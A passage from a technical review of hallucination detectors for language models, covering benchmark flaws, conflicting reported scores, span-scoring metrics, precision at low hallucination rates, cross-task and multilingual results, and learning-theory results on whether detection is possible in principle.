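The 0.98 score should be read with care, because a detector in ordinary use has no reference answer. If the correct answer is the reference itself, it matches perfectly, and almost any false answer will match less well. The high score therefore shows that the label is easy to recover from the prompt, but not every detector recovers it. SAPLMA, the early probe for false statements, scored only 0.54 on the same data.

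A second experiment is more persuasive. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, DRIFT, classifies the changes in hidden states between four layers. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers and 0.62 when the model answered the questions freely. The new answers also needed new labels, which could explain some of the drop.

Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in HaluEval without using reference answers. They converted examples into vectors with an entailment model and plotted them. Hallucinated and correct answers formed separate groups in HaluEval but were mixed together in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+. This separation is consistent with their fine-tuned detector's near-perfect F1 on HaluEval.

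### Conflicting numbers in *PARALLAX*

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also conclude that no detector works on RAGTruth, where they report scores of 0.43 to 0.57 for all 22. But their main table lists 0.78 for a classifier trained on how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers, and 0.39 for a probe called PRISM. Several other results also differ between parts of the paper.

| AUROC | Main table | Elsewhere in the paper |
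|---|---|---|
| Best detector on RAGTruth | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| DRIFT on HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT on medical questions | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Detector trained on corrupted answers, HaluEval | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Text comparison on HaluBench | 0.77 | about 0.50 |

DRIFT's confidence interval on HaluBench, 0.889 to 0.938, also seems too narrow. It is about the width that 500 test answers would give, but the paper describes holding out a fifth of each dataset, which would leave 100 answers and should make the interval more than twice as wide. The scores may therefore include answers that were not held out.

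The conflicting text-comparison scores on HaluBench matter most for the paper's argument. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as freely generated text and use it to show that SAPLMA and DRIFT really work, with scores of 0.91. A text-comparison score of about 0.50 would support that claim, but 0.77 would not. The higher figure is more plausible because most of HaluBench's false answers were deliberately produced with language models. Another detector that supposedly requires prepared answers also ran on HaluBench and scored 0.97.

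### SAPLMA on RAGTruth: 0.46 or 0.78?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured an AUROC of 0.46 for SAPLMA on RAGTruth, slightly worse than guessing. Li and colleagues measured 0.70 to 0.78 for the same kind of probe on nominally the same dataset. The two tests differ in almost every respect.

| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the answers | RAGTruth's original six models | The model being probed |
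| Source of the labels | Human annotators | GPT-4o-mini |
| Models probed | Llama 3.3 70B | Two Llama and two Qwen3 models, 3 to 14 billion parameters |
| Classifier | Logistic | Small neural network |
| AUROC | 0.46 | 0.70 to 0.78 |

The first entry is partly an inference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe RAGTruth's answers as generated freely by "the model", but they used RAGTruth's expert labels, which exist only for the responses that Niu and colleagues collected from six models, all older than Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3 must therefore have been processing other models' answers.

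Both the author and the labeller changed between the two tests, and neither team varied one while holding the other fixed. The author could matter because a model's hidden states can reflect its uncertainty about an answer only if it wrote that answer. Token probability, which depends on that uncertainty, scored 0.52 in the first test and 0.62 to 0.74 in the second. The labeller could matter because GPT-4o-mini's mistakes may follow visible features of the text, such as wording, and a probe trained on its labels can learn to predict those mistakes.

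Neither change is enough to explain a score near chance. Singh and colleagues' small reader models scored 0.81 to 0.84 on RAGTruth's original answers and human labels, though they had far more training data and also used a separate checker's score.

Model size is a less likely cause. Both teams probed Llama 3.3 70B on HaluEval questions, and SAPLMA scored 0.54 on the prepared answers and 0.80 on the model's own. On TruthfulQA, the two teams' scores were much closer, at 0.75 and 0.81.

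Chance does not explain the result either. With 100 test answers, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.70 would almost never score as low as 0.46, while one that guesses would usually score between 0.38 and 0.62.

One difference in scoring explains a little of the gap. Li and colleagues use the test answers to decide whether a high score should mean "hallucinated" or "correct", so their AUROC never falls below 0.5, and a result of 0.46 becomes 0.54. This rule inflates results more on small test sets. On the 33 programming answers in one of their tests, a detector that guessed at random would average about 0.59.

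Two fairly easy experiments would separate the main possible explanations. Researchers could have GPT-4o-mini relabel RAGTruth's original answers, which would change only the labels. They could also probe Llama 2 on the RAGTruth answers it wrote and on those other models wrote, with human labels for both. Until someone runs such tests, the 0.46 is poor evidence that probes fail on natural errors, and the 0.78 is poor evidence that they would agree with human annotators.

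### Span scores depend on the metric

When a detector marks words, evaluators must also decide how much its marking has to overlap with the annotator's to count as correct. Belikova and Rykov give an example in which the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00 as both the metric and the unit that the annotator marked change.

The choice of metric alone makes a large difference to a detector's score. Suppose a summary mentions "Zac Goldwin", and the detector and the annotator disagree only about whether to mark the first name. Of the metrics in the table, exact match requires identical boundaries. Character F1 combines precision and recall over characters, and intersection over union divides the number of characters both marked by the number either marked. DetEval, adapted from a metric for finding text in images, requires the detector to cover at least 80% of the annotator's span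 and at least 40% of the detector's marking to fall within that span. Span coverage F1, which Belikova and Rykov propose, accepts any prediction that lies entirely inside an annotated span.

| Metric | Detector: "Goldwin"; annotator: "Zac Goldwin" | Detector: "Zac Goldwin"; annotator: "Goldwin" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Character F1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Intersection over union | 0.64 | 0.64 |
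| DetEval | 0 | 1 |
| Span coverage F1 | 1 | 0 |

DetEval and span coverage give opposite verdicts on both predictions, although the detector found the wrong name each time.

The same thing happens with real annotations. When Belikova and Rykov scored Mu-SHROOM's annotators against one another, they also tried a broader reference that included every character any of the other annotators had marked, rather than only those a majority had marked. This raised span coverage F1 from 0.410 to 0.750, but lowered DetEval from 0.574 to 0.239 and exact match from 0.288 to 0.071.

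Belikova and Rykov's span coverage metric is easy to exploit. Marking a single character inside each annotated span gives a perfect score, although it covers only 3.1% of the hallucinated text on average. The same marking has a character F1 of 0.057. They therefore recommend reporting span coverage together with a metric that measures how much hallucinated text the detector found.

### When hallucinations are rare

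Most test sets contain far more hallucinations than a deployed system should produce. Chen and colleagues list the hallucinated share as 50% for HaluEval's questions, 35% for TRIVIA+ and 29.1% for RAGTruth's questions. OpenAI found a major incorrect claim in 4.8% of GPT-5-thinking's responses to ChatGPT users.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated outputs and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. If 5% of 10,000 outputs are hallucinated, the detector flags 400 of the 500 hallucinated outputs and 950 of the 9,500 correct ones. Its precision is 400/1,350, or about 30%, so about seven in ten flagged outputs are correct.

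The general formula, for a hallucination rate h, a recall r and a false-alarm rate f, is

precision = rh / (rh + f(1 − h))

The table applies it to the same detector at three hallucination rates.

| Hallucinated outputs | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% |

AUROC is the same in all three rows, so it does not show how many flags will be false. At a hallucination rate of 5%, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to 4.2%, with no loss of recall, for half of its flags to be right.

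AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, including ones that nobody would choose. For example, two detectors could both have an AUROC of 0.85. As the threshold loosens, the first detector's recall rises steadily from zero to 80% at a false-alarm rate of 10%, then more slowly to 100%, which it reaches only when it flags everything. The second detector's recall rises steadily from zero to 100% at a false-alarm rate of 30%. If reviewers can tolerate false alarms on 10% of correct outputs, the first detector catches 80% of the errors and the second only 33%.

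The second detector is better for someone who must catch every error. Out of the 10,000 outputs, it would flag 3,350 to catch all 500 errors, whereas the first would have to flag all 10,000. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.85, so that figure can't be used to choose between them.

The false-alarm rate can also change once a detector is in use. Correct answers to ordinary questions may be easier to recognise than those in a deliberately difficult test set, or they may cover subjects that are new to the detector. A team that plans to use a detector therefore needs to measure false alarms on a sample of its own correct outputs. The sample has to be large, because with only 100 outputs a single false alarm raises the measured rate from 0% to 1%.

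### What a sound test reports

Chen and colleagues list seven properties of a good test set. They consider two essential, namely errors that models made naturally and test labels that people have verified. The other five are long sources, training labels with realistic mistakes, both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, several generators and several subject areas. Of the 24 datasets they compare, only their own has all seven, which is to be expected because they built it to match their list.

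Even when the data is good, readers need to know how a score was produced. The RAGTruth dispute would be much easier to settle if both teams had stated which model wrote each answer and had checked a sample of labels against a second source. Researchers should also explain how they treat refusals, and report the number of test answers and a confidence interval. They should use data separate from the test set to choose the threshold and to decide whether a high or low score indicates hallucination.

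Every test should include simple baselines. Predicting from answer length alone, or with a classifier given only the answer, would reveal many shortcuts. Flagging everything shows how much of an F1 score comes only from the share of hallucinations in the test set. For span detectors, one annotator's score against the others is a realistic target if the report specifies the unit and the metric.

AUROC is worth reporting for comparisons, but a user also needs recall and the false-alarm rate at a stated threshold, and precision at the hallucination rate expected in use. Belikova and Rykov add that authors should describe the training labels and explain how they combined verdicts on spans or claims into a verdict on the whole response.

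Published running times should be read as carefully as accuracy figures. Li and colleagues timed their detectors on up to 100 examples per dataset and reported 4.5 seconds for perplexity and 444 seconds for semantic entropy, which needs five extra answers per question. They reported only 5.1 seconds for SAR, which also needs five extra answers, so that figure almost certainly leaves out the time taken to generate them.

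## Do detectors work on new tasks, models and languages?

A detector that works on one model's trivia answers may fail on code, on another model or in another language. Most published tests cannot rule this out, because they cover only a few question-answering datasets and one or two models. *OpenHalDet*, by Li and colleagues, tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with every detector scoring the same answers.

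### Questions, summaries, code and tool calls

Eight of the datasets contain various kinds of questions. The other nine cover answers based on retrieved passages, one-sentence news summaries, school maths, science problems that require theorems, short Python programs, calls to software tools, and multiple-choice reading questions in many languages. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters wrote their own answers, plus five extra answers per question for the detectors that compare samples.

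GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer by comparing it with the references. "Hallucinated" here means any wrong answer, including a wrong sum or a faulty program. Detectors that need training learned from 60% of a dataset and were tested on another 20% of it.

The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. PRISM is a probe that reads hidden states after a prompt about truthfulness.

| Task | SAPLMA | PRISM | Token probability | SelfCheckGPT, similar sentences | EigenScore | Semantic entropy |
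|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.760 | 0.729 | 0.620 | 0.625 |
| Retrieved passages | 0.780 | 0.802 | 0.708 | 0.700 | 0.565 | 0.513 |
| Summaries | 0.666 | 0.677 | 0.644 | 0.615 | 0.508 | 0.521 |
| School maths | 0.833 | 0.811 | 0.783 | 0.734 | 0.721 | 0.509 |
| Science problems | 0.699 | 0.805 | 0.645 | 0.739 | 0.513 | 0.613 |
| Code | 0.712 | 0.678 | 0.638 | 0.674 | 0.721 | 0.666 |
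| Tool calls | 0.932 | 0.875 | 0.832 | 0.788 | 0.622 | 0.602 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.682 | 0.614 | 0.692 | 0.738 | 0.530 | 0.648 |

SAPLMA's score ranges from 0.67 on summaries to 0.93 on tool calls. Among the question sets alone, it ranges from 0.72 on questions that combine several documents to 0.92 on trivia. The detectors' ranking also changes, but a probe trained on the benchmark's labels came first in 24 of the 32 combinations of four models and eight tasks. Three of the eight exceptions were on code.

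No detector scored above 0.70 on summaries with any of the four models, and the labels may be part of the reason. GPT-4o-mini treated the BBC reference summary as the acceptable answer, but Maynez and colleagues found these references mostly unfaithful to their articles. A summary could therefore be labelled correct for repeating an invented detail from the reference, or hallucinated for faithfully reporting different details.

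The code results are uncertain because one of the two code sets has only 33 test answers. For Llama 3.2 3B, the 95% confidence interval for token probability on that set runs from 0.30 to 0.77. The tool test involves only a single call, so it provides little evidence about agents that take many steps. Li and colleagues list interactive agents and very long inputs among the settings they did not cover.

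### Is it the access or the labels?

Li and colleagues found that access to a model's internals raises the best score, but this may partly reflect the use of labels. On Llama 3.1 8B, the four best detectors overall all read hidden states and scored 0.757 to 0.784, against 0.732 for token probability. Those four also learned from the benchmark's labels, which token probability doesn't use. EigenScore and CCS read hidden states but don't learn from labels what an error looks like, and they scored only 0.623 and 0.574.

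One of the four is listed as a semantic entropy probe, but according to the paper's appendix, it was trained to predict whether answers were right. Its score is therefore not evidence for the label-free method that Kossen and colleagues proposed.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu made a fairer comparison in *PARALLAX* by using the same labels to train one classifier on token probabilities and others on hidden states. With Llama 3.3 70B, the token-probability classifier scored 0.62 on TruthfulQA and 0.76 on HaluBench, while SAPLMA, which uses hidden states, scored 0.75 and 0.91. So hidden states seem to add something beyond the labels, at least on these two datasets. Training on labels does not guarantee a high score, however. In *OpenHalDet*, another trained probe, which tracks how hidden states change between layers, scored 0.611 on Llama 3.1 8B.

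### What the detectors cost to run

Li and colleagues also timed the detectors on Llama 3.2 3B, using up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. Token probability, SAPLMA and PRISM took under five seconds. Asking the model to state its confidence took 11 seconds, while asking it to grade its own answer took 174 seconds, because the first reply is about three tokens long and the second averaged 68.

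Most detectors that compare five extra answers took between 434 and 444 seconds, nearly all of it spent generating the answers. Calculating semantic entropy takes 74 milliseconds per question, so a team that has already generated the answers can try several ways of comparing them in little extra time.

These timings leave out labelling, which takes the most effort in building a probe. SAPLMA averaged 0.583 in the timing runs, where it had only about 60 training answers per dataset, and 0.725 on the same four datasets with the full training data. Each timing run had only about 20 test answers, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the five-second timing probably understates the work needed to build an accurate probe.

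### Moving a probe to another dataset

*OpenHalDet* trains and tests each probe on the same dataset, but a user would often have to train a probe on one kind of text and apply it to another. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tried this with DRIFT, their probe of changes between layers, on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives AUROC for four of the datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
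|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.640 | 0.602 | 0.725 | 0.507 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.595 | 0.586 | 0.522 |
| HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.595 | 0.804 | 0.522 |
| RAGTruth | 0.452 | 0.501 | 0.307 | 0.437 |

The best transfer is from HaluEval to HaluBench, at 0.725. A simple explanation is that about two-thirds of HaluBench's examples come from HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead attribute the result to the two datasets being of the same type, although their own tables put them in different types. Without the HaluEval and HaluBench pair, transfers between the six datasets average 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

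The 0.307 is worse than guessing because the probe trained on RAGTruth tended to give HaluBench's correct answers higher scores than its incorrect ones. Probes trained on medical and legal questions did the same, at 0.327 and 0.346. Whatever these probes had learned to associate with errors was more common in HaluBench's correct answers.

This is weaker evidence against transfer than it looks. The probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.437 on RAGTruth itself, so it had learned nothing useful to transfer. DRIFT also uses 49,164 numbers per answer, and most of the datasets supplied only about 400 training answers, so it can easily fit quirks of one dataset.

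Other probes have worked better when the type of text stayed the same. Obeso and colleagues moved theirs from general to medical answers, and Tan and colleagues moved theirs from trivia to science questions. Orgad and colleagues' probes did worse when the task also changed. A new subject therefore seems to be a smaller problem than a new kind of task.

### Larger models

A probe normally has to be retrained for each model because their hidden states differ, but the same method seems to work across models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu retrained SAPLMA for 12 open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, and it scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on HaluBench and between 0.63 and 0.87 on TruthfulQA.

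Output-based signals can weaken as models get larger. Li and colleagues ran some of their tests on Llama 3.3 70B, and the change was clearest on trivia.

| Detector, on trivia | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.920 | 0.720 |
| Token probability | 0.910 | 0.788 |
| SAPLMA | 0.917 | 0.871 |
| MIND, another trained probe | 0.869 | 0.865 |

This fits Chauhan's explanation that larger models make more of their errors confidently and repeatedly. The pattern doesn't hold on every dataset, though, as SelfCheckGPT's score rose from 0.578 to 0.678 on one of the code sets.

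None of these models is close to the frontier. Developers of the strongest commercial models rarely let outsiders read hidden states, so the published evidence for probes comes almost entirely from open models. Probes therefore have the least public evidence on large models, even though they look best on small ones. Chauhan tested token probabilities and repeated answers on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old. Tests on newer commercial models, such as *HalluHard*'s with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, have mostly checked claims against evidence found by search.

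### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, which could weaken two of the usual signals. Averaging token probabilities over hundreds of tokens of reasoning would hide a low-probability answer, just as it hides one wrong name in a translation. Looking only at the answer token may not help, because once the reasoning contains "so she was born in 1958", the model will probably repeat 1958 with a probability close to 1, even if the year had a low probability when the model first wrote it.

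Detectors that compare samples have a different problem. On the maths problems in *OpenHalDet*, which the models solved step by step, semantic entropy scored only 0.51 to 0.62, while a simple measure of shared wording scored 0.69 to 0.82. A likely cause is that semantic entropy groups samples only if they entail each other, which two worked solutions rarely do even when they reach the same answer. Most samples would then form their own groups. Grouping only the final answers should avoid this.

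Token probability held up better on the same problems, at 0.63 to 0.78, so it is still informative when the answer includes a short worked solution. This may not apply to models trained to think at length, because their reasoning is much longer than a solution to a school maths problem.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu included two models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length. On HaluBench, SAPLMA scored 0.865 with the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.911 with the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the models were apparently given HaluBench's prepared answers instead of using reasoning to produce their own.

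Finding errors in a model's reasoning is a separate task from judging its whole response. *OpenHalDet* gives each response a single label, so a solution with a wrong step and the right final answer can count as correct. A detector that scores well on *OpenHalDet* may therefore be bad at finding wrong steps.

Working in steps can help the detector itself. *PROBE* (Zhang, Belcak and colleagues, 2026) divides the checking of summaries, answers and restyled texts into four steps: splitting the output into claims, finding evidence, evaluating it, and locating the error. All the tested models did considerably better with these steps than with a single prompt. Finding evidence was the hardest step, and fine-tuning improved it substantially. Splitting alone had done little for checkers on LLM-AggreFact, so the gain probably comes mainly from the later steps. These tests cover finished outputs, and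 a detector for faulty reasoning would also have to decide whether each step of the reasoning follows from the ones before.

### Results by language

In Vazquez and colleagues' Mu-SHROOM competition, the LLM voting system by Hikal and colleagues came first in Arabic and Basque, second in German, Swedish and Finnish, and third in Czech, Farsi and French. Prompted LLMs can therefore compete in a language as small as Basque. But a rank only compares a system with the other entries, which may all have done badly in Basque.

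Ranks also depend on the measure. In English, Bala and colleagues ranked 42nd on overlap with the annotators' spans but 24th on correlation between their confidence scores and the human labels.

The competition then moved to scientific text in *SHROOM-CAP* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025). A later round, described in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026), used images. Its 27 teams had to mark the hallucinated characters in answers to questions about a picture and classify each error as an invention, a wrong description, misread text, a miscount or something else. The table gives the leading system's scores in each language. Correlation compares the detector's probability for each character with the share of annotators who marked it, and overlap is intersection over union.

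| Language | Correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| French | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Chinese | 0.61 | 0.53 |

English scored lowest, which is unusual, but the differences are small. The four tests are also not fully independent, because the questions were machine-translated from English. They don't show how detectors handle questions that Italian or Chinese speakers would themselves ask.

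The ranking of the teams is uncertain too. Vázquez and colleagues randomly resampled the test set 25,000 times and ranked the systems each time on how well they found and classified errors. The leading English system had an average rank of 2.9, but its 95% interval ran from 1st to 10th. The metrics also do not directly measure whether a system was right to leave an answer unmarked. Systems left 31% to 46% of answers unmarked, while annotators found no error in only 16% to 26%.

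The same competition tested whether detectors depend on the models that produced their training data. The training answers came from five open models, but a third of the test answers contained errors that people had written on purpose. Detectors ranked similarly on these answers and on randomly chosen model outputs, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.91 depending on language and metric. Detectors that did well on the models' errors therefore tended to do well on errors written by people, although their scores on the two sets often differed.

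All four languages have plenty of training text. For languages with little, the most detailed results are from translation, where most external models did much worse on Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. *OpenHalDet*'s multilingual questions come from Belebele, which exists in 122 language variants, but Li and colleagues report only one score for Belebele. A detector could fail completely in one of those languages, and readers couldn't tell from the average.

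## Could a general detector exist in principle?

A detector that fails in one language or on one task might only need more data or a better design. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether any design could work in general. They proved that no detector can if it is trained only on true statements, but that one can if its training also includes false statements labelled as false. Both proofs concern a very abstract version of the task, and the negative result rules out much less than "impossibility" suggests.

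### Truth as an unknown set

The model starts with a list of all possible statements and a collection of candidate sets, each containing the statements that would be true in one possible world. One of these sets, K, contains the statements that are actually true. The detector can check whether a statement belongs to any given candidate set, but it does not know which set is K.

The detector receives true statements one at a time, in any order, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the generator can produce a given statement. After each example, it classifies the generator as either producing only true statements or able to produce some false ones. The detector succeeds if its classifications are all correct from some point on. It has no deadline and unlimited computing power.

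Karbasi and colleagues adapted this set-up from identification in the limit, a problem E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. In Gold's problem, a learner receives the same kind of examples and has to settle on K itself.

### A case that no run of true examples settles

Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In World 0, every statement is true. In World 1, only statement 1 is false, in World 2, only statement 2 is false, and so on. If the generator can produce every statement, it never hallucinates in World 0, but in each of the other worlds it can produce one false statement.

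An opponent who chooses the order of the examples can defeat any detector. The opponent shows 1, 2, 3 and so on until the detector answers "no hallucination", which it must eventually do because World 0 may be real. Say this happens after statement 50. The opponent then skips 51 and continues with 52, 53 and 54. All the examples so far fit World 51, so the detector must eventually switch to "hallucination". When it does, the opponent shows 51, and the examples fit World 0 again. After the detector switches back, the opponent skips another number.

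If the detector ever stops switching, its final verdict is wrong. If it switches forever, every statement eventually appears, so World 0 is the real one and the detector never settles on the correct verdict.

In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition for identification. Each candidate set needs a "tell-tale", a finite group of its statements that no strictly smaller candidate also contains. World 0 has none, because any finite group of statements also fits a world whose one false statement lies outside the group. Without World 0, the learner can identify the remaining worlds by guessing that the lowest-numbered statement not yet shown is false. From some point on, this guess is always right.

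Many collections do not meet the condition. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) notes that Gold's negative result covers even the simple languages that finite automata, a very basic kind of machine, can produce. But every finite collection meets the condition, since a few examples are enough to rule out each smaller set. So does the collection that Karbasi and colleagues use as an illustration, which consists of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2 and so on. The smallest multiple of a number is the number itself, so a learner can go by the smallest example so far. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly state that no detector exists for this collection, but this does not affect their theorem.

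### Why detection is as hard as identification

The theorem states that a collection allows hallucination detection in the limit exactly when it allows identification in the limit. The proof converts any program that does one into a program that does the other.

A detector can run a program that identifies K and compare the program's current guess with what the generator can produce. At step t, the detector searches the first t statements on the list for one that the generator can produce but the guessed set does not contain. Once the guess is right, the detector needs only finitely many steps to find any false statement that the generator can produce.

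The other direction uses the detector to find K. The learner discards every candidate that lacks one of the true examples, but this never removes a candidate that contains all of K plus some false statements. To catch those, the learner runs the detector on each remaining candidate, treating it as a generator's output. The detector eventually flags the candidates that contain false statements, and the learner picks the first candidate on the list that passes both checks.

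Producing true statements is easier than detecting hallucinations, because a generator can choose what to output, while a detector has to judge the whole set of statements the generator could produce. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* that a program can learn to produce true statements for any list of candidate languages, as long as each is infinite. In the numbered worlds, a program that outputs a new number each time makes at most one false statement, whichever world is real.

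### What false examples add

In the second theorem, the detector receives every possible statement, correctly labelled true or false, and detection becomes possible for every collection. In the proof, the detector looks up the statements labelled false and answers "no hallucination" until it finds one that the generator can produce. In World 51, the deciding entry is "51, false".

Karbasi and colleagues conclude that negative examples are "fundamentally necessary" and that this supports training with human feedback. Their proof supports that only weakly, because its detector finds an error only after someone has labelled that same error. They leave open how many false examples a detector would need if it could generalise from one false statement to another, and whether it could tolerate wrong labels.

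*PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) later showed another way around the negative result, without expert labels. In its statistical setting, a learner begins with a candidate set much larger than the true set. A random statement from the candidate set is almost certainly false, so the learner can treat a few such samples as false examples, use them to find a smaller candidate set, and repeat. Similarly, a random date is the wrong birthday for a given person 364 times out of 365.

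Charikar and Kleinberg (2026), in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, instead add information to the true examples. They prove that any collection of languages becomes identifiable if each example comes with a suitable "computational trace", an extra string of symbols. A detector could then identify the true language K and compare the generator with it as before. But someone has to supply the traces, because they are defined from K.

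Pairs of statements are less useful if nobody marks which one is true. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, show that a learner can identify strictly fewer collections of candidate sets from such pairs than from true examples. If two candidate sets have no statements in common, one true statement is enough to tell which set is correct, but a stream of pairs with one statement from each set is consistent with both.

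Mistakes in the data can reverse this. If World 0 is excluded and the list of true examples may contain one false entry, a list of all the numbers fits every remaining world, so identification fails. With pairs, every correct pair in World 51 contains 51, so that world can still be identified despite any finite number of bad pairs.

### Generating text and judging it

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues connect a model's errors to a classification task that they call "Is-It-Valid". They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Half the test examples are valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training data, and half are errors picked at random with equal probability. The model serves as the classifier. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

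error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between how often the model's outputs are above the threshold and how often training texts are. The first stage of training tends to make δ small.

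Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 80% of people and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability for everyone else. Each question has one valid answer and 364 errors, so the threshold is 1/364. For people whose birthdays the model hasn't learned, every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore misjudges a fifth of the valid examples and none of the errors, a misclassification rate of 10%. Here δ is 0, so the model's error rate must be at least 0.200 − 0.003 = 0.197. The actual rate is 0.199.

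Kalai and colleagues conclude that generating valid text is harder than judging whether text is valid. This is compatible with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's results because the setups differ. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator can keep to safe statements, and they compare it with a learner that receives no false examples. Kalai and colleagues' model has to reproduce the whole distribution of its training text, and their classification task includes labelled errors.

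### Can a model check itself?

The inequality sets a lower limit on a generator's errors, but it gives little information about whether the same model could detect them. For a birthday that never appeared in training, the proof treats the true date as drawn at random after training, so no classifier that depends only on the training data can beat chance on the Is-It-Valid test. But a checker that rejected every date for an unfamiliar person would be correct on about 364 of every 365 guesses the model makes. It would score only 50% on the test because half of the test examples are valid.

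The test can also make a classifier look far better than it is. Suppose a model gives the right date a probability of 0.6 and one wrong date 0.4. Both are above the threshold, so the classifier accepts them. It misjudges only one of the 364 possible errors, for a misclassification rate of about 0.14%. Yet the model gives that wrong date in 40% of its answers, and the classifier accepts it every time. A higher threshold would reject the wrong date here, but not if the wrong date were the more probable one. Random errors are easier to reject than those a model makes, much as trained detectors found planted errors easier to catch than natural ones.

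Self-checking does reduce errors, but models also give fewer correct answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), this held for all four models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not.

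In a simulation of a well-calibrated model in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the valid answers. Good calibration does not prevent this loss. A model that is right 75% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 75% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

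### What the impossibility result does not cover

Most detectors classify one output at a time, and for that task true examples are enough in every collection. The detector can label a statement false until it appears among the examples, and true from then on. Since every true statement eventually appears, the label is eventually right. This detector would be useless because it rejects every true statement it has not yet received, but it meets the theorem's standard of success. The impossibility arises because the theorem requires a single verdict on infinitely many possible outputs.

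That verdict also does not reflect how rare the errors are. In World 51, a checker that accepted every statement would be wrong about only one, although no detector can determine whether the generator is free of errors. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying the easier question of whether the share of false outputs exceeds some threshold.

The negative theorem assumes a detector that cannot look anything up. If the detector could ask a reliable source whether any given statement is true, it could check the generator's possible outputs one by one and would eventually reach any false one. Real searches are less reliable, but they still supply information that the theorem excludes. A detector that compares a summary with its article does not have to identify an unknown truth, because it has the article.

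A limited domain helps for a related reason. If a railway timetable is complete, a train not listed in it does not run, so a list of true statements is enough to expose an invented departure. Drawing examples at random would not help in the same way. Karbasi and colleagues had an opponent choose the examples to keep the proofs simple, and they state that their results also hold for random examples.

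Some later papers drop these qualifications. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the theorem as proof that detection is impossible from correct examples alone, without mentioning the collections for which it is possible. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) relies on a different theorem, under which every computable model gets infinitely many questions wrong. It correctly argues that a second model checking the first cannot eliminate hallucinations, because the theorem applies to the checker too. But the two models need not fail on the same questions, so the checker can still catch many errors.

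*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) replies that the number of errors matters less than their probability. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but people would almost never ask them. The paper proves that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired, but it does not show that anyone could obtain such data. Kalai and colleagues also reject inevitability, pointing out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know".

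A program can avoid errors by answering very few questions. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore treats the problem as a trade-off between avoiding errors and guaranteeing answers to a wide range of questions. A detector faces the same trade-off, since it can catch every hallucination by flagging everything, including correct content.

*Innovation* (2026) assumes that few of the statements missing from the training data are true, and that each is equally likely to be true. If at most 1,000 of a million unseen statements are true, a model that can produce even one unseen statement has at least a 99.9% chance of being able to hallucinate. Under these assumptions, a detector that flagged every statement missing from the training data would miss no hallucinations and would seldom be wrong. But the second assumption fails whenever a model can work out an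 answer, such as the sum of two six-digit numbers that it never saw added in training.

A theorem in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) is closer to the failures of real detectors. It covers detectors that flag an answer when the model's confidence is below a fixed threshold. If the training data contain a strong but misleading correlation, a broad class of regression models learns it and makes confident predictions even for cases that were not in the data. A model might learn that people with a certain surname are usually Swedish, and confidently give that nationality to someone with the surname who is not. No fixed threshold then works for the cases that the correlation covers. The theorem does not assume an opponent or an infinite set of outputs. Experiments with small neural networks showed the same effect, and detection got worse as the misleading correlations grew stronger.
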